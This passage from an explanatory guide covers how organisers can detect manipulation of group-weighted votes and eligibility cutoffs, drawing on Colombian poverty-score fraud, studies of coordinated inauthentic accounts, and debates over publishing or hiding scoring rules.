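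Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, looked for signs of cheating in a Colombian poverty score that ran from 0 to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The government gave local officials the formula in the second half of 1997. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over time. National household surveys, which didn't affect anybody's benefits, had no such gap. They also checked whether officials had become better at finding poor families, but the numbers of interviews in richer and poorer neighbourhoods had stayed roughly constant.

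The researchers then looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. In one municipality, about 45,000 people interviewed on a single day all had a score of 31. They flagged about 415,000 people in total. Their method ranked places by the share of repeated answers and flagged the top fifth, so it would have flagged some people even if everyone had been honest. The stronger evidence is that 97% of those flagged fell below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in a national survey.

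Some irregularities were probably mistakes rather than cheating. In 720 municipalities, recorded incomes didn't match the formula, possibly because staff had entered the wrong minimum wage. Recalculating everyone's score wouldn't have exposed most of the cheating, because the scores generally matched the false answers.

When many people suddenly change group, they may have moved, converted or corrected a mistake, so the number of changes alone isn't much help in spotting false claims. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares 1,140 coordinated bots with 1,140 genuine users in one dataset and finds that the two sets had similar distributions of change in their actions.

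The direction and timing of changes are more informative. Suppose people have usually moved from A to B as often as from B to A. If 12 people change group just after the organiser announces a vote, the chance that at least 11 of them move from B to A is about 0.3%. The organiser should still look for an event that affected only B, such as a new form that confused its members.

**Members of new groups vote alike**, perhaps because they have common interests or follow the same news. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that people can also coordinate openly and harmlessly, as in online fan communities. Software that looks for coordinated accounts usually links accounts that act alike and searches for dense clusters of links, but it finds such clusters almost everywhere.

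Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested this on 26 known influence operations mixed with ordinary accounts. For each pair of accounts, they measured the average time between the two accounts' actions on the same item, such as a post or link. They then redrew the times at random in 100 trials to see how often chance produced an average gap as short.

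The result depends on how the test models chance. One version of the model spread each account's actions evenly over the period when it was active, which made any shared reaction to news look suspicious. Another drew times from everyone who had acted on the same item, which allowed for popular posts but hid some real coordination. Across four versions, the share of cases that should be easy to detect according to the theory ranged from 36% to 84%. An organiser should at least allow for the rush of votes after a reminder or before a deadline.

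In ten cases, detection was impossible according to one version. The main search method found a significantly dense cluster in all ten, but never identified the operation's members better than chance. When the researchers combined all types of action, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the suspicious cluster belonged to the operation, depending on the version. The method did better on single types of action where detection was easy according to the theory, but it still typically missed over 60% of the operation's accounts, even though the researchers had given it the number of accounts to find.

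Small groups are especially hard to find. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score of −ln(p) − 1, where p is the chance of such close timing if the accounts are independent. Independent pairs average zero. If eight fakes join 100 genuine participants, the formula for fast detection methods requires the fakes' pairs to average at least √108/7, or about 1.5. The real operations averaged 0.7 when the score allowed for each account's usual hours. This comparison is a rough guide because the formula is meant for large populations. Still, eight fakes are enough to change the winner under square-root weights.

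Evidence that doesn't depend on opinions is more convincing. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes one network in which 21 of 68 accounts had automatically generated usernames and many had empty profiles, and another whose accounts posted within five-minute intervals. None of these signs is proof, since real people also keep default usernames, but several together justify an identity check.

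The organiser can check a random sample of accounts from the new group and from an older one for fakes. If 30% of a group's accounts are fake and the check never misses a fake, a sample of ten has about a 97% chance of including at least one. If everyone is real, the group may still have split to gain weight. The organiser can recalculate the result with the new groups merged, and needs to investigate the members' motives only if the winner changes.

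**The result depends on one boundary.** This may just mean that the vote was close. To check, the organiser can make similar small changes to all the boundaries. If many of these changes reverse the result, the vote was close. If only one does, the organiser should ask who drew that boundary, when, and what they knew about people's preferences. For a cutoff such as an age or income, the organiser can also compare how many people fall just above and just below it, as Camacho and Conover did. An unusual cluster on one side suggests that people are changing their answers to qualify.

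### What to publish

Organisers often keep rules secret to stop people from gaming them. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017) describes public officials who feared that a tax-fraud model would become less useful if its weights were public. They also worried that auditors who knew the weights might investigate according to their own idea of the model, and that the fraud they found would then become data for the next version.

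Secrecy can reduce gaming in the short run. In the final stage of the Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues paid people if an algorithm classified them as, for example, high earners. People who didn't know the rule often changed their habits in the wrong direction. Showing people the rule increased the average error of a standard algorithm by 23%.

The researchers also built an algorithm that gave less weight to habits that were easy to fake. When they published its rule, its error was only 8% higher than that of the standard algorithm with a secret rule. When they kept both rules secret, it did at least as well as the standard one. The comparisons used a few hundred weekly results from people acting alone, so they don't show how an organised faction would respond. But they suggest that designers should choose a rule that would still work if it were published, even if they plan to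 keep it secret.

Secrecy protects group weights less than it protects a complicated algorithm, because a faction can exploit the weights without knowing the formula. For example, adding 30 supporters of Y to A helps Y under all three rules in the 60/40 example. People can also often guess which groups are scarce, as volunteers for a climate assembly might.

Publishing a rule can improve decisions in some settings. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) models a firm that judges people partly by a trait that only correlates with quality and partly by one that contributes to it. Once everyone knows the rule and can fake the first trait, they have more reason to invest in the second, which can leave the firm better off. This argument doesn't apply well to identity claims, because a person who falsely claims to belong to B hasn't improved anything.

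Telling only insiders was dangerous in Colombia because the officials who received the formula could also change the data. The jump at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. It seemed smaller where more people read newspapers and there were more community organisations, although Camacho and Conover call this evidence suggestive. The government later changed the formula and began checking people's answers against 34 public and private databases, according to Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation.

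Secrecy can also protect the organiser. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that decision-makers can use fears of gaming to hide bias or careless work. They propose publishing error rates, which carry little risk of gaming, and requiring an explanation when the rates differ sharply between groups. For example, if a membership panel rejects 3% of claims to belong to A and 12% of claims to belong to B, the organiser would have to justify the difference or disclose more.

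Disclosure can also vary by audience and over time. The Computational Democracy Project doesn't describe attacks on Polis in its public guide, but offers to discuss defences with organisations that use Polis. X publishes the code for Community Notes but delays the release of some data, though the delay didn't stop the simulated attackers.

For group weights, an organiser can safely publish the formula, the membership rule, the size of each group and the result under other reasonable weights. People can't challenge an unfair weighting without these. The exact triggers for fraud checks should stay private, because an attacker who knows them can stay just below them. An independent auditor should see the triggers and the individual records, while the public sees how many accounts the checks removed from each group and how many appeals succeeded. Totals for very small groups also need care, because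 if all three members of a group support Y, publishing the group's result reveals how each of them voted.
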